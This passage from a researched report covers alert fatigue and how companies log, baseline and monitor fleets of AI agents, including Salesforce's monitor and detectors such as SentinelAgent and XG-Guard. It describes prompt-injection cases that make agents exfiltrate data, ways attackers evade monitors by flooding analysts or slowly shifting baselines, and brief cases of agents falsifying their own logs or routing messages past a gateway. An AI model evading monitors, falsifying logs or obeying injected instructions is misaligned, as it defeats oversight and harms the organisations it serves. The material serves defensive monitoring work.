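Layman and Roden summarise earlier experiments in which people who were told that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on it about that often. When people had no good way to check an alarm, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore every one. Those experiments didn't include an alarm that was right only once in 1,050 times, as the invented company's is. But if its analysts also acted on alerts about as often as the alerts were right, they would ignore nearly all of them, including nearly all the real ones.

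Alert fatigue may have contributed to the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a new $1.6 million system detected the attackers' malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff were sceptical of the system, but this is conjecture about a single case. A shortage of time in Bangalore cannot explain the failure, since someone there read the alarm and passed it on.

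People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when there is no alarm for them to distrust. Psychologists study this with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In many of these experiments, participants miss about 10% of targets when half the images contain one, and 30% to 40% when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares searches where the target appeared in about half of trials with searches where it appeared in no more than 30%, usually 2% to 5%.

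People might miss targets because they become worse at telling them from other items, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso and colleagues separated these two causes and found a large shift towards demanding more evidence, 1.8 standard deviations, but no reliable change in the ability to tell items apart. Small studies found the largest shifts, which may mean that journals published striking results more readily, so the true effect could be smaller.

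The shift was stronger when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Analysts seldom get feedback that quickly, so these laboratory results may overstate how much rarity affects them. Layman and Roden gave no feedback, which may be why they found no clear drop in recall. When people classify items without feedback in related tasks, they can even apply a category more broadly as it becomes rare. For analysts, that would mean more unnecessary escalations instead of more misses.

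Experience does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Inserting short periods in which targets are common and searchers get feedback on their answers has had some success. In experiments, people reported targets more readily for a while after these periods, even though targets had become rare again.

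Real attacks are even rarer among alerts than targets are in most of these experiments. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. That is a tenth of the invented company's precision. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied conditions closer to these, using millions of search trials, and concluded that people are highly prone to miss exceedingly rare items. However, their subjects searched images, while an analyst can open logs, compare records and phone a supplier, and may catch an error that a quick look would miss.

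Attention also declines with time on a task, even when alarms are reliable. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, say that an experienced analyst's ability to spot threats can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. They rely on a study in which 20 military and civilian cyber defenders monitored a graph of traffic while watching for three suspicious network addresses. Guidetti and colleagues consider that task too simple to represent real security work. The defenders also had to watch continuously, whereas analysts who open alerts one at a time can usually pause between them.

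### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres, five of them in the United Kingdom. A lead analyst estimated that 99% of the alarms at his or her centre were false positives and said that staff still had to look at them. The study's title comes from this one person's estimate, and the interviews suggest that most of these alarms were not mistakes by the software.

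Some interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which the software reports something that did not happen, from "benign triggers", in which it correctly reports something that turns out to be legitimate. One rule, for example, flagged outdated versions of Java, a software platform. It identified them correctly, but many companies knowingly kept old versions, so the rule produced a large number of alarms that nobody would act on. Another company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes a table of data. The analysts could not switch the rule off, since a real attacker might use the same words.

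The distinction between false positives and benign triggers may also explain why studies differ on how much false positives matter. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem, but in their own survey, 14 of 20 people agreed that their tools often produced them and two disagreed. Analysts who do not count benign triggers as false positives will report fewer false positives for the same workload.

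The base-rate calculation counts benign triggers as false positives because the activity is harmless, but a more accurate detector would not prevent them. When the supplier in the invoice example changes banks, the detector correctly flags the account as new. An analyst needs to know that the supplier announced the change before closing the alert, so the company could reduce the work by attaching the announcement to the alert.

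Missing context of this kind wasted much of the interviewees' time. At one centre, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another analyst worried about a customer whose traffic stopped on Fridays, then learned that Friday was not a working day there. Agent fleets probably produce many similar cases, because a new model, tool or set of instructions can change the behaviour of thousands of agents overnight.

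### Approving what agents want to do

People who use coding agents often face a related task, approving the agent's actions before it takes them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

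Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless, so a high approval rate does not itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid participants doing coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

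The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files at risk. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline over a session, since people who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making its automatic check the default, and had an interest in a favourable comparison. Even so, these objections are unlikely to fully explain a figure as low as 13.6%.

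The result does not apply directly to analysts who read alerts. A permission request interrupts a user who wants the agent to finish and can approve with one click, and most requests concern routine commands that no detector has flagged. An analyst reviews cases that a detector has already flagged, usually has no stake in the task, and can look up other records. The two jobs become more alike if a company holds its agents' payments until a reviewer releases them, because checking then delays someone's work.

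Teams of agents could make approval harder. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that one operation by five agents may produce five separate approval requests, and that an attacker could time a dangerous request for a busy period. They also warn that an approval screen may show what the first agent intends but hide what the others will do. In the invoice session, an employee might approve "pay this invoice" without seeing that the bank account came from the document itself. Nguyen and colleagues drafted their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it, so these are plausible risks, not observed attacks.

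### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can try to use up reviewers' limited time. Guidetti and colleagues describe "prevalence denial" attacks, which flood a security team with harmless signals to wear down its attention before the real attack. *RADAMS* (2021) uses the term "informational denial-of-service" for such floods and proposes managing analysts' attention as a defence.

Agents may be especially exposed because many read text from outsiders. A sender can fill harmless documents with wording that resembles an attack, and each document may set off an alert without breaking any rule. Suppose someone causes 20 of the invented company's agents to raise five extra alerts an hour each. Over an eight-hour shift, that adds 800 alerts to the 144 that the analysts can handle. If the analysts picked alerts at random, they would have about a 15% chance of opening any given one, including the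 alert about the real attack.

These numbers are invented. Flooding analysts with alerts has drawbacks for the attacker, because a sudden sixfold rise is easy to notice and analysts who trace the extra alerts to one sender can set them aside together. A patient attacker might instead add a few false alarms each day until the analysts decide the rule is useless and switch it off.

### Signs of overload

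Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures of alert fatigue: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Each organisation sets its own limits, and exceeding any one of them counts as alert fatigue. To measure accuracy, the organisation must know the correct answers for at least a sample of alerts, but other signs of fatigue are visible in ordinary records.

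A growing backlog is the most obvious of these. If the invented company receives 200 alerts a day and can review 144, it will have 1,120 unopened alerts after 20 days, which would take nearly eight days to review. The age of the oldest unopened alert is often more informative than the length of the queue, because analysts who take the newest or easiest alerts first can leave the same few waiting indefinitely.

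Analysts may review alerts faster because they have become more skilled or because they are tired. Layman and Roden found that participants made decisions faster as the session went on, but could not tell which was the reason. Faster reviews are more worrying when the number of alerts is also rising, or when analysts close alerts without opening the records they need to judge them.

Closing alerts in bulk can hide a backlog by emptying the queue. It is reasonable when a hundred alerts share one known cause, such as a new tool, but a bad sign when they have only their age or a low severity score in common. Ndichu and colleagues list skimming by severity among the habits that overloaded analysts develop, and warn that sophisticated attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. Judging analysts by the number of cases they close, as some security centres do, may encourage bulk closing.

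Disabling detection rules is the most permanent way to reduce the workload. In the Prophet Security survey, 40% of respondents said their organisations had disabled rules or considered doing so because they could not investigate the resulting alerts. Some Claude Code users similarly reduce the number of permission requests they review. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

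Analysts can also mute part of a rule by adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer raises an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. After the false alert about the supplier's new bank, for example, the invented company's analysts might exclude that supplier from the rule on new accounts. If they forget to remove the exclusion, the rule will not raise an alert when a criminal later sends an invoice in the supplier's name with a different account number.

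## Recording agent traffic and learning what is normal

An analyst can check an alert in ten minutes only if the company has recorded what its agents did and knows what they usually do. The records have to link the steps of each task, and the company has to update its baseline of normal behaviour as the agents change, which they do often.

### What to record

Besides the time, sender, receiver and session, the log entry for a tool call needs the tool, the data it read or changed, and the result. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, adds the authority behind each action: who requested it, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, and whose permission it used. The bank transfer in step 11 of the invoice session might produce this entry:

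| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Session and step | Session 20417, step 11 |
| Earlier steps that led to it | 8 (payment request) and 10 (approval) |
| Sender and receiver | Payment agent, bank tool |
| Person behind the request | The employee who sent the invoice |
| Agent version and model | Payment agent 3.2, with the name of its language model |
| Permission | May pay invoices up to €10,000 |
| Data used | Supplier's bank account, from step 4 |
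| Result | Paid, with a reference number |

The row on data would help an analyst trace the payment in the earlier example back to what the reader reported, and so find the false bank account. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls for this kind of history so that an auditor can reconstruct which agent read which data, under what permission, and which results an agent combined into the final output.

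The log entries are linked by a session identifier, which the coordinator creates in step 1 and every agent has to pass on with each request. If one agent drops it, the log may still contain every step, but nobody can tell which request led to which payment. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), Agent A gives a task to Agent B, which calls an outside service. The log contains B's call but doesn't show that A started the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this an attribution gap, and considers such a call more dangerous than one without a valid login because it passes every formal check.

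*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) measured how much linking records across agents helps to identify the agents at fault after an attack on a multi-agent system. Across 15 cases, each pairing a protocol with a class of risk, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 29.7% with the systems' own logs and 95.5% with the linked records. The linked records also contained more detail, such as plans and the reasons for choosing an agent, so a shared identifier alone would probably achieve less.

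Companies can't assume that their software already keeps such records. MCP, the common protocol for tool calls, has no audit trail by default, according to *MCP-38* (2026). OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises software telemetry, is developing a common format for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent, its version, the conversation, the data source and the language model. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging tools widely record model and tool calls, but less consistently record messages between agents and the permissions behind an action. An analyst would need those last two most to check the false approval in step 10.

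The record also has a gap when agents from different companies work together. Each company can log its own side, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can join the two logs without shared infrastructure. The paper proposes that companies agree on common identities and sign their own parts of the log, so that later changes are detectable.

### Where to record it

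A company can record traffic inside each agent, at a gateway that messages pass through, or at the system that receives a tool call.

| Place | What it records well | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Prompts, plans, choice of tool | What a program does after the agent starts it; anything a compromised agent leaves out |
| Gateway | Messages and tool calls from many agents, in one format | Traffic that takes another route; what happens inside an agent |
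| System being called | What actually changed, such as a completed transfer | Why the agent acted; messages between agents; often, which agent it was |

Most of the logging tools that Wang, Sun and colleagues reviewed work inside the agent, where prompts and plans are easiest to capture. But *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can escape this logging. The log may show that the agent ran a script successfully, but not that the script copied a password file. An agent that controls its own log can also falsify it, as METR found in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

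*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent gateway as a layer between agents and the tools and other agents they call. It can check permissions and connect the logs of a whole fleet without changes to the agents. Some products cover only part of this traffic. *GatewayBench* (2026) describes MCP gateways as a single connection point between an agent and its tool servers, so a company that installs one still needs another way to record messages between agents. A gateway also can't record messages that bypass it, such as those on the message board that OpenAI's agents set up.

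Monitoring the company network can reveal some of the bypassing traffic, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists four limits. A network monitor can detect a connection to an AI provider but not which program made it. It misses models that run locally and laptops outside the office, unless the laptops carry extra software. Encryption also increasingly hides even the name of the server.

The system an agent calls has the best evidence of what happened, but it may record the wrong actor. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that systems often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. The remedy is a login credential that names both the person and the agent. Even then, an attacker who steals the credential will appear in the log as the trusted agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with five other cybersecurity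 agencies, warns that such logs look legitimate and delay detection. According to TechInformed, the guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems, so operators can compare an agent's reports with other systems' records.

AgentSight, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, makes this comparison on a single computer. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core. These capture the agent's exchanges with its language model in readable form, the programs the agent starts, and the files and connections those programs open. AgentSight then links a model's answer to an action using three clues: whether the agent started the program that acted, directly or through other programs; whether the program acted within a fraction of a second of the answer; and whether a file name, address or command from the answer reappears in the action.

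In one test, a coding agent followed a link in a project's instructions to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it send out the computer's list of user accounts. AgentSight merged 521 recorded events into 37, and a second language model detected the attack. The tool slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. These results show that a tool can link an agent's intentions to its actions without slowing it much, but Zheng and colleagues did not report a false-positive rate. The method also works only on computers that the company controls.

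### Message content and metadata

Storing the text of every message is fairly cheap. At 2 kilobytes each, the invented company's 5 million messages a day would take up 10 gigabytes. Logging the full input to every model call costs more, because that input often repeats the conversation so far. In a session of 50 messages, storing the whole history each time would mean saving 1,275 messages (1 + 2 + … + 50) instead of 50. Across 100,000 sessions a day, that comes to about 255 gigabytes.

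Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Agents' messages may contain salaries, medical details or customers' trade secrets, and logging them creates another copy that intruders could steal. OpenTelemetry's format leaves out message content unless the operator chooses to include it. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required tools that capture prompts to let operators turn capture off, and gave privacy as the first reason.

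A company that keeps only metadata, such as the sender, receiver, time, size and tool, will miss some attacks. When the reader agent reports a false bank account, the same agents exchange the same number of messages and call the same tools as in an honest session. Analysts also need message content, such as the supplier's announcement that it has changed banks, to close false alerts. According to TechInformed, the joint guidance from the six agencies recommends monitoring prompts, memory and internal reasoning as well as tool calls.

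As a compromise, the company can keep metadata for a year but content for only a few weeks, and let analysts open the content only when there is an alert. It can also compare some values without storing them in readable form. For example, it could replace each bank account number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same account would always produce the same code, so the monitor could still detect a mismatch between step 4 and the purchasing database. Someone who stole the log without the key could not recover the number.

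### Building a baseline

To build a baseline, the company first chooses features, which are numbers it can calculate for each session, such as how many database records an agent reads, how many tools it calls and how much it pays. A useful feature changes when an attacker does something harmful and is otherwise fairly stable. If the company worries that someone will use the records agent to copy the purchasing database, the number of records read per session is an obvious choice.

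Next it collects data from a period without a known incident, ideally several weeks that include busy times such as the end of the month. Suppose the records agent read 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 records in ten sessions. A real baseline needs many more sessions, but the calculation is the same. The mean is 4. The average squared distance from the mean is also 4, and its square root, 2, is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the values are.

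The company can then express how unusual a new session is by its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

deviation = (value − mean) / standard deviation

A session that reads 7 records has a deviation of 1.5, and one that reads 40 has a deviation of 18. With a threshold of 3, the monitor marks any session that reads more than 10 records.

The number of alerts this produces depends on how the data are distributed. If the numbers followed a bell curve, 0.135% of the 100,000 daily sessions would exceed the threshold, producing 135 alerts, almost the entire budget of 144. Ten independent features with the same threshold would produce about 1,340. Real counts seldom follow a bell curve, since most sessions are small and a few are very large. Whatever the distribution, no more than 10% of sessions can lie at least three standard deviations above the mean, but that could still mean 10,000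 alerts a day.

The company can avoid the assumption by sorting the quiet period's sessions and setting the threshold at the value that only one in 700 exceeded, which matches its budget. This works well for the whole fleet but poorly for single agents. If four agents take part in each session, each of the 5,000 agents appears in about 80 sessions a day, or 1,120 in two weeks. An agent's threshold would then depend on its one or two largest sessions.

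Finally, the company has to update the baseline. A simple method gives the old mean a weight of 95% and the latest day's average a weight of 5%. If the records agent's usual number rises from 4 to 6 because of a new kind of invoice, the baseline will reach only about 5 after two weeks. With a weight of 20% for the latest day, it will reach 5.9. Faster updating reduces false alerts after a harmless change, but it also adjusts the baseline to an attack sooner.

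### Harmless changes

Most departures from a baseline have a harmless cause. A new agent has no history to compare against. A changed prompt may make an existing agent check every invoice twice, and a new task may send it to a database it has never used. A change in who uses an agent can also alter what it does.

Such changes are frequent. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* covers businesses that consistently used its agents from February 2025 to April 2026, and reports that the number of active agents nearly tripled. According to CX Dive, creating and activating an agent took less than two days on average, and actions per account grew by 31% a month. At that rate, a total grows about 25-fold in a year, and a two-week-old baseline is already 13% too low. Salesforce sells agents and these figures describe its committed customers, so other companies may change more slowly. Counting actions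 per session instead of per account would remove much of the effect, because adding agents would no longer look like a change in behaviour.

New agents alone could keep analysts busy. If the invented company replaced 1% of its 5,000 agents each day and needed 14 days to learn what each new one normally did, 700 agents would lack a reliable baseline at any time. *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from Exabeam, which sells behaviour monitoring, notes that many agents exist only for a single operation. These agents never acquire a baseline of their own, but the invented company could compare them with earlier agents that did the same job, such as all previous invoice readers.

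A new version of the underlying language model is harder to deal with than a new agent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that such an update invalidates any baseline learned from the old model's reasoning. Continuing to use the old baseline would produce false alarms or, worse, false confidence. The paper recommends suspending the affected agent until its operator has built and tested a new baseline. This is sensible for an agent that controls a power station, but it could stop the invented company's entire fleet. The company might prefer to run the new model on copies of recent tasks and build the new baseline before switching.

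Running old tasks again also gives an estimate of how much will change. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the probability that two successive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering it or passing it to a person:

drift = P(outcome of old version ≠ outcome of new version)

If 80 of 1,000 test requests have a different outcome, the drift is 8%, and the company knows which 80 to inspect. Drift is not necessarily a fault, because some of the new outcomes may be better. The measure also misses changes within an outcome, such as when both versions decide to pay an invoice but the new one pays a different account.

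Monitors can use scores that separate harmful changes from harmless ones. *MCPShield* (2026) looks for gradual changes in tool servers by comparing their recent behaviour with an earlier period, and uses a language model to score the drift from 1 to 5. The model is instructed to give high scores only to behaviour that conflicts with a tool's description or has risky side effects. A server that adds a tool would get a low score, while a weather tool that starts reading password files should get a high one.

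### Attacks that become normal

An attack may already be under way during the quiet period used for learning. Suppose that in one session in ten, an attacker used the records agent to copy 40 records. If the other sessions were like those in the earlier example, the mean would rise from 4 to 7.6 records and the standard deviation from 2 to about 11, which would raise the threshold from 10 to just over 40. The monitor would then never mark the attacker's sessions, even though each reads ten times as many records as an ordinary one.

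The median, or middle value, is harder to distort. It would stay at 4 because it doesn't depend on how far the largest values lie from the middle. A threshold based on the median and the typical distance from it would still catch the attacker. But this protection fails once most of an agent's sessions are malicious, which could happen if someone compromised the agent before its first day. Comparing the agent with others that do the same job would then work better.

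An attack that starts later can enter the baseline through the updates. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of ordinary security logs, calls this baseline normalisation. Detectors pick up sudden changes but can lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour continues. A patient attacker could take a few more records each week and let the threshold rise. To prevent this, the company could also compare current behaviour with an old, dated baseline. It would then have to explain every large difference since that date, and most of these differences would come from legitimate changes.

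Other attackers may never deviate from the baseline. An attacker who has stolen the payment agent's credential can make transfers of ordinary size at ordinary times. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models tuned to normal behaviour are ineffective against such impersonation until a clear anomaly appears.

### Salesforce's monitor

Salesforce, a business software company, has given one of the most detailed accounts of using baselines to monitor a large fleet of agents. In a March conference talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described how its security team monitors Agentforce, the company's platform for building agents. According to a summary based on the talk's transcript, the team covers 55,000 customer organisations. On a typical day, more than 12,000 agents are active and receive about 1.8 million prompts, and the monitor produces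 fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation.

The team used baselines because customers build their own agents, and no fixed list of rules could describe correct behaviour for all of them. The second reason is that the prompts belong to the customers and Salesforce does not read them, so the monitor examines what agents do with data.

The monitor compares each session with what is normal for the user, for the agent and for the organisation. Some features measure how much data an agent takes, such as the number of database calls in a session and the share of available data that the agent reads. Others measure how sensitive or unusual the data is, based on whether a field contains personal information, how often agents normally read it, and whether this agent has read it before. The monitor measures how far a session is from each baseline in standard deviations, and combines the three comparisons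 to set an alert's priority. It adds each day's sessions to the baselines.

The agent's own baseline is new, since older security products mostly profiled people and machines. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a page on the same website as the summary, argues that agents are more predictable than people because each has a narrow job. It also says that a deviation on all three levels (user, agent and organisation) is nearly impossible by chance. That would be true if the levels were independent, but they describe the same session. When an employee asks an agent for an unusually large annual report, the session may look abnormal on all three.

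Two of the team's ideas failed. The first was to score the complexity of database queries, because the team expected attackers to write complicated ones. But agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better. The second was to combine several tables of metadata to give each query more context, which took a great deal of computing. When the team rebuilt the monitor to use a single table, retraining took a third as long.

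Early on, the logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent was responsible, so the team could not tell a busy employee from a compromised agent. The team had to work with Salesforce's engineers to include the user, the agent and the action in each entry.

At Salesforce, a new agent sets off many noisy alerts for about its first 14 days. The speakers advised other teams to plan for this, because analysts who aren't warned about these alerts may stop trusting the monitor. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has established the best learning period for different kinds of agents. An agent that handles tax returns, for example, might need a year.

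The monitor is also slow. It builds its baselines overnight and detects suspicious sessions 12 to 24 hours after they happen. That may be soon enough to stop someone copying a database over several weeks, but not to stop a bank transfer. Salesforce planned to score sessions while they were running and, eventually, to shut down extreme cases automatically.

The talk reported a low alert rate of one for every 60,000 prompts, but it didn't count messages between agents. A single prompt can lead to dozens of messages and tool calls or to none, so the invented company can't apply the ratio to its 5 million messages.

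More importantly, the summary gives no recall figure. The team was still scoring past alerts as right or wrong and had not yet run a planned exercise in which colleagues would attack the system. The speakers also recommended adjusting a detector until it produces the desired number of alerts, so the figure of fewer than 30 a day may partly reflect how many the team chose to review. A monitor that picked 30 sessions at random would create the same workload and find almost no attacks. Salesforce has shown that baselines can produce a manageable queue for a very large fleet, but not how many attacks reach that queue. Its features would probably miss the false bank account in the invoice session, because every agent there reads its usual data.

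### Coding agents that resemble intruders

Many companies already have a baseline of sorts in their older security software. Its rules were written on the assumption that an employee's computer rarely opens command shells, reads stored passwords and connects to unknown servers, all within a few minutes. That combination used to be a good sign of an intruder, but coding agents now do all of it as part of ordinary work.

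*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) analysed 16.9 million alerts from customers of the security company Intezer. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) involved AI tools, and the number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The article also mentions 18-fold growth in six months, but a 685% rise is just under eightfold, so the exact rate is uncertain. The alerts came from ordinary security software, not from monitors of agents' messages.

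| Intezer's category | Share of AI-related alerts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | A rule for ransomware reacts to the genuine installer of Anthropic's desktop app |
| Risk without an attack | 5.8% | An agent copies every stored password to a file in order to read one |
| Real attack | 0.02% | A fraudulent email uses an AI company's name as bait |

The last row amounts to about 15 alerts. Fishbein found no confirmed attack that an organisation's own agent had carried out.

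In one case, security software reported a possible reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control a computer. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had started a command shell, which looked for a free port and launched a Python program on the same computer. An intruder might start the same chain of programs, but this one connected only to the developer's own machine. In another case, the code editor Cursor used a known technique for stealing passwords from memory, apparently while trying to fix a fault. Nobody was attacking, but the agent had exposed real secrets, so an analyst who dismissed the alert as normal coding agent activity would have missed a serious risk.

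Severity labels offered little help. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all AI-related alerts with a "critical" verdict, all triggered by a coding agent setting up its working environment. Switching off such rules for every coding agent would be dangerous, because agents that run with their permission checks disabled were the largest source of false alarms and are also the ones an attacker could exploit most easily.

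Intezer sells automated alert triage, so it benefits if companies believe that most of these alerts waste analysts' time. It also classified the alerts itself, and any attack it failed to recognise would count as noise. Its software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically and sent 5.4% to an analyst. The large share of harmless alerts is plausible, since the examples show why old rules misfire, but the 0.02% figure depends on how well Intezer recognises attacks.

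Fishbein recommends correcting the noisiest rules and running agents in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine with limited access. Isolation reduces what a compromised agent can reach. It also separates the agent's actions from the employee's in the log, so the company can build a baseline for each. If a shell opens on a developer's computer at three in the morning, the analyst can then see at once whether the agent or the developer's account opened it.

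## Testing detectors built for messages between agents

Salesforce's monitor mostly uses counts, such as how many records an agent reads. Researchers have built detectors that use more of the evidence: the text of messages, who sent them to whom, the whole course of a task, or the internal state of the language model behind an agent. Many do well in their own tests, but those tests contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does, and few harmless cases. Each day the invented company has 100,000 sessions, about ten of them malicious, and time to review 144 alerts, so it must recalculate the published results for its own traffic before it can use them.

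### Agents as nodes, messages as edges

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that draws each task as a graph, with points (nodes) for agents and tools, joined by lines or arrows (edges) for messages and tool calls. The monitor first reads the system's configuration and draws every connection it allows. While a task runs, the monitor draws a second graph of the connections the agents use.

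SentinelAgent uses ready-made language models to check each node in the graph for problems such as invented tool calls, and each edge for injected instructions. It then compares the path through the graph with a library of attack paths, which a language model drafts and security experts revise. If the path matches, SentinelAgent repeats its checks along that path with a stricter standard. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person.

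He and colleagues rejected the simpler option of treating every unexpected path as an attack, because it would cause too many false positives. Their library could also cause many. In their first case study, three agents sort a user's email, summarise it and send replies. An attacker's email gets the assistant to forward a link to a malicious website. This attack follows the same path as an ordinary automatic reply. The procedure, taken literally, would therefore send a person every automatic reply in which the other checks found nothing.

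The second case study uses Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs three others. The attack uses a text file with a note that the file can only be read by running it as a program. The program then uploads a private file to an outside server. SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both studies, but He and colleagues report no recall, false-positive rate or AUROC. Their results show that the method can work, but not how many alerts it would raise.

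*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, a detector that uses the text of messages to compute an anomaly score for each agent. It first converts each agent's message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for every token (a word or part of a word), because an attack may take up only a few words of a long, otherwise harmless message. A neural network then mixes in information from connected agents, and adds each agent's own vector back so that this information does not obscure it.

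Next, XG-Guard averages the vectors of all agents in the conversation to get its theme, and measures each agent's distance from that theme. Suppose each message were a single number, and four agents sent 1, 1, 2 and 8. The theme would be 3 and the distances 2, 2, 1 and 5, so the fourth agent would stand out. The method assumes that most agents are honest. If three compromised agents all sent 8 and the honest one sent 1, the theme would be 6.25 and the honest agent would look like the attacker.

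XG-Guard calculates one distance from whole messages and another from tokens, puts both on the same scale, and combines them:

score = message distance + *c* × token distance

Here *c* is the covariance of the two distances, which is positive when agents that are unusual on one distance tend to be unusual on the other, and negative when they tend not to be. The token distances also show a reviewer which words raised the score. The false bank account would be a hard case, because a message with the wrong account number is still plainly about paying an invoice.

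Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard on conversations in which attackers had changed some agents' instructions, misused their tools or planted false memories. AUROC ranged from 0.871 to 0.996. Pan and colleagues write that it was above 0.90 in every setting, but their results include 0.871 and 0.898. They do not report the number of agents, the share that were malicious, recall or a false-positive rate.

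XG-Guard also labels the three agents with the highest scores as attackers, however low those scores are. In a conversation without an attacker, all three labels are false alarms. The invented company would get about 300,000 false alerts a day from its 100,000 sessions of four agents each, so it would have to replace this rule with a threshold.

It is unclear how much the more elaborate graph methods add. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for recognising failed tasks, with no attackers involved. On one set of coding tasks, an adapted version of G-Safeguard, a graph neural network that learns from labelled examples, got an AUROC of 0.824. A linear model with hand-built features got 0.819, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Results from graph detectors that learn without labels depended heavily on the random numbers used to start their training,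 so a single good result is weak evidence that the detector works.

### Why AUROC does not fix the alert load

AUROC measures only how often attacks score higher than harmless cases. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold, but the number of alerts depends on the threshold, and especially on the few harmless cases with the highest scores.

Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above every harmless session, and the remaining 10% above half of the harmless sessions. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detector B scores every attack above 90% of harmless sessions, but ranks attacks and the other 10% of harmless sessions in random order. Its AUROC is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

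| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Malicious sessions found per day | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless sessions flagged per day | 0 | 9,000 |

To find nine attacks, detector B has to flag 90% of the 10,000 harmless sessions that it confuses with attacks.

Real detectors can also raise many false alarms. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) retested G-Safeguard on prompt injections between agents and got an AUROC of 0.943. At the threshold they used, G-Safeguard detected 82% of malicious cases but also flagged 20% of harmless ones.

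AUROC gives a rough idea of the scale of the problem because 1 − AUROC is the average share of harmless cases that rank above an attack. At XG-Guard's best result, this share is 0.44%. If the invented company got the same result on whole sessions, an average of about 440 harmless sessions a day would rank above an attack, compared with about 12,900 at XG-Guard's worst result.

### Logs of whole applications

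*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the log of a whole task as one item. The log records when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model and every use of a tool. LumiMAS extracts two sequences from the log: figures on each agent's work, such as its duration and number of tokens, and a vector for each piece of text the language model produced.

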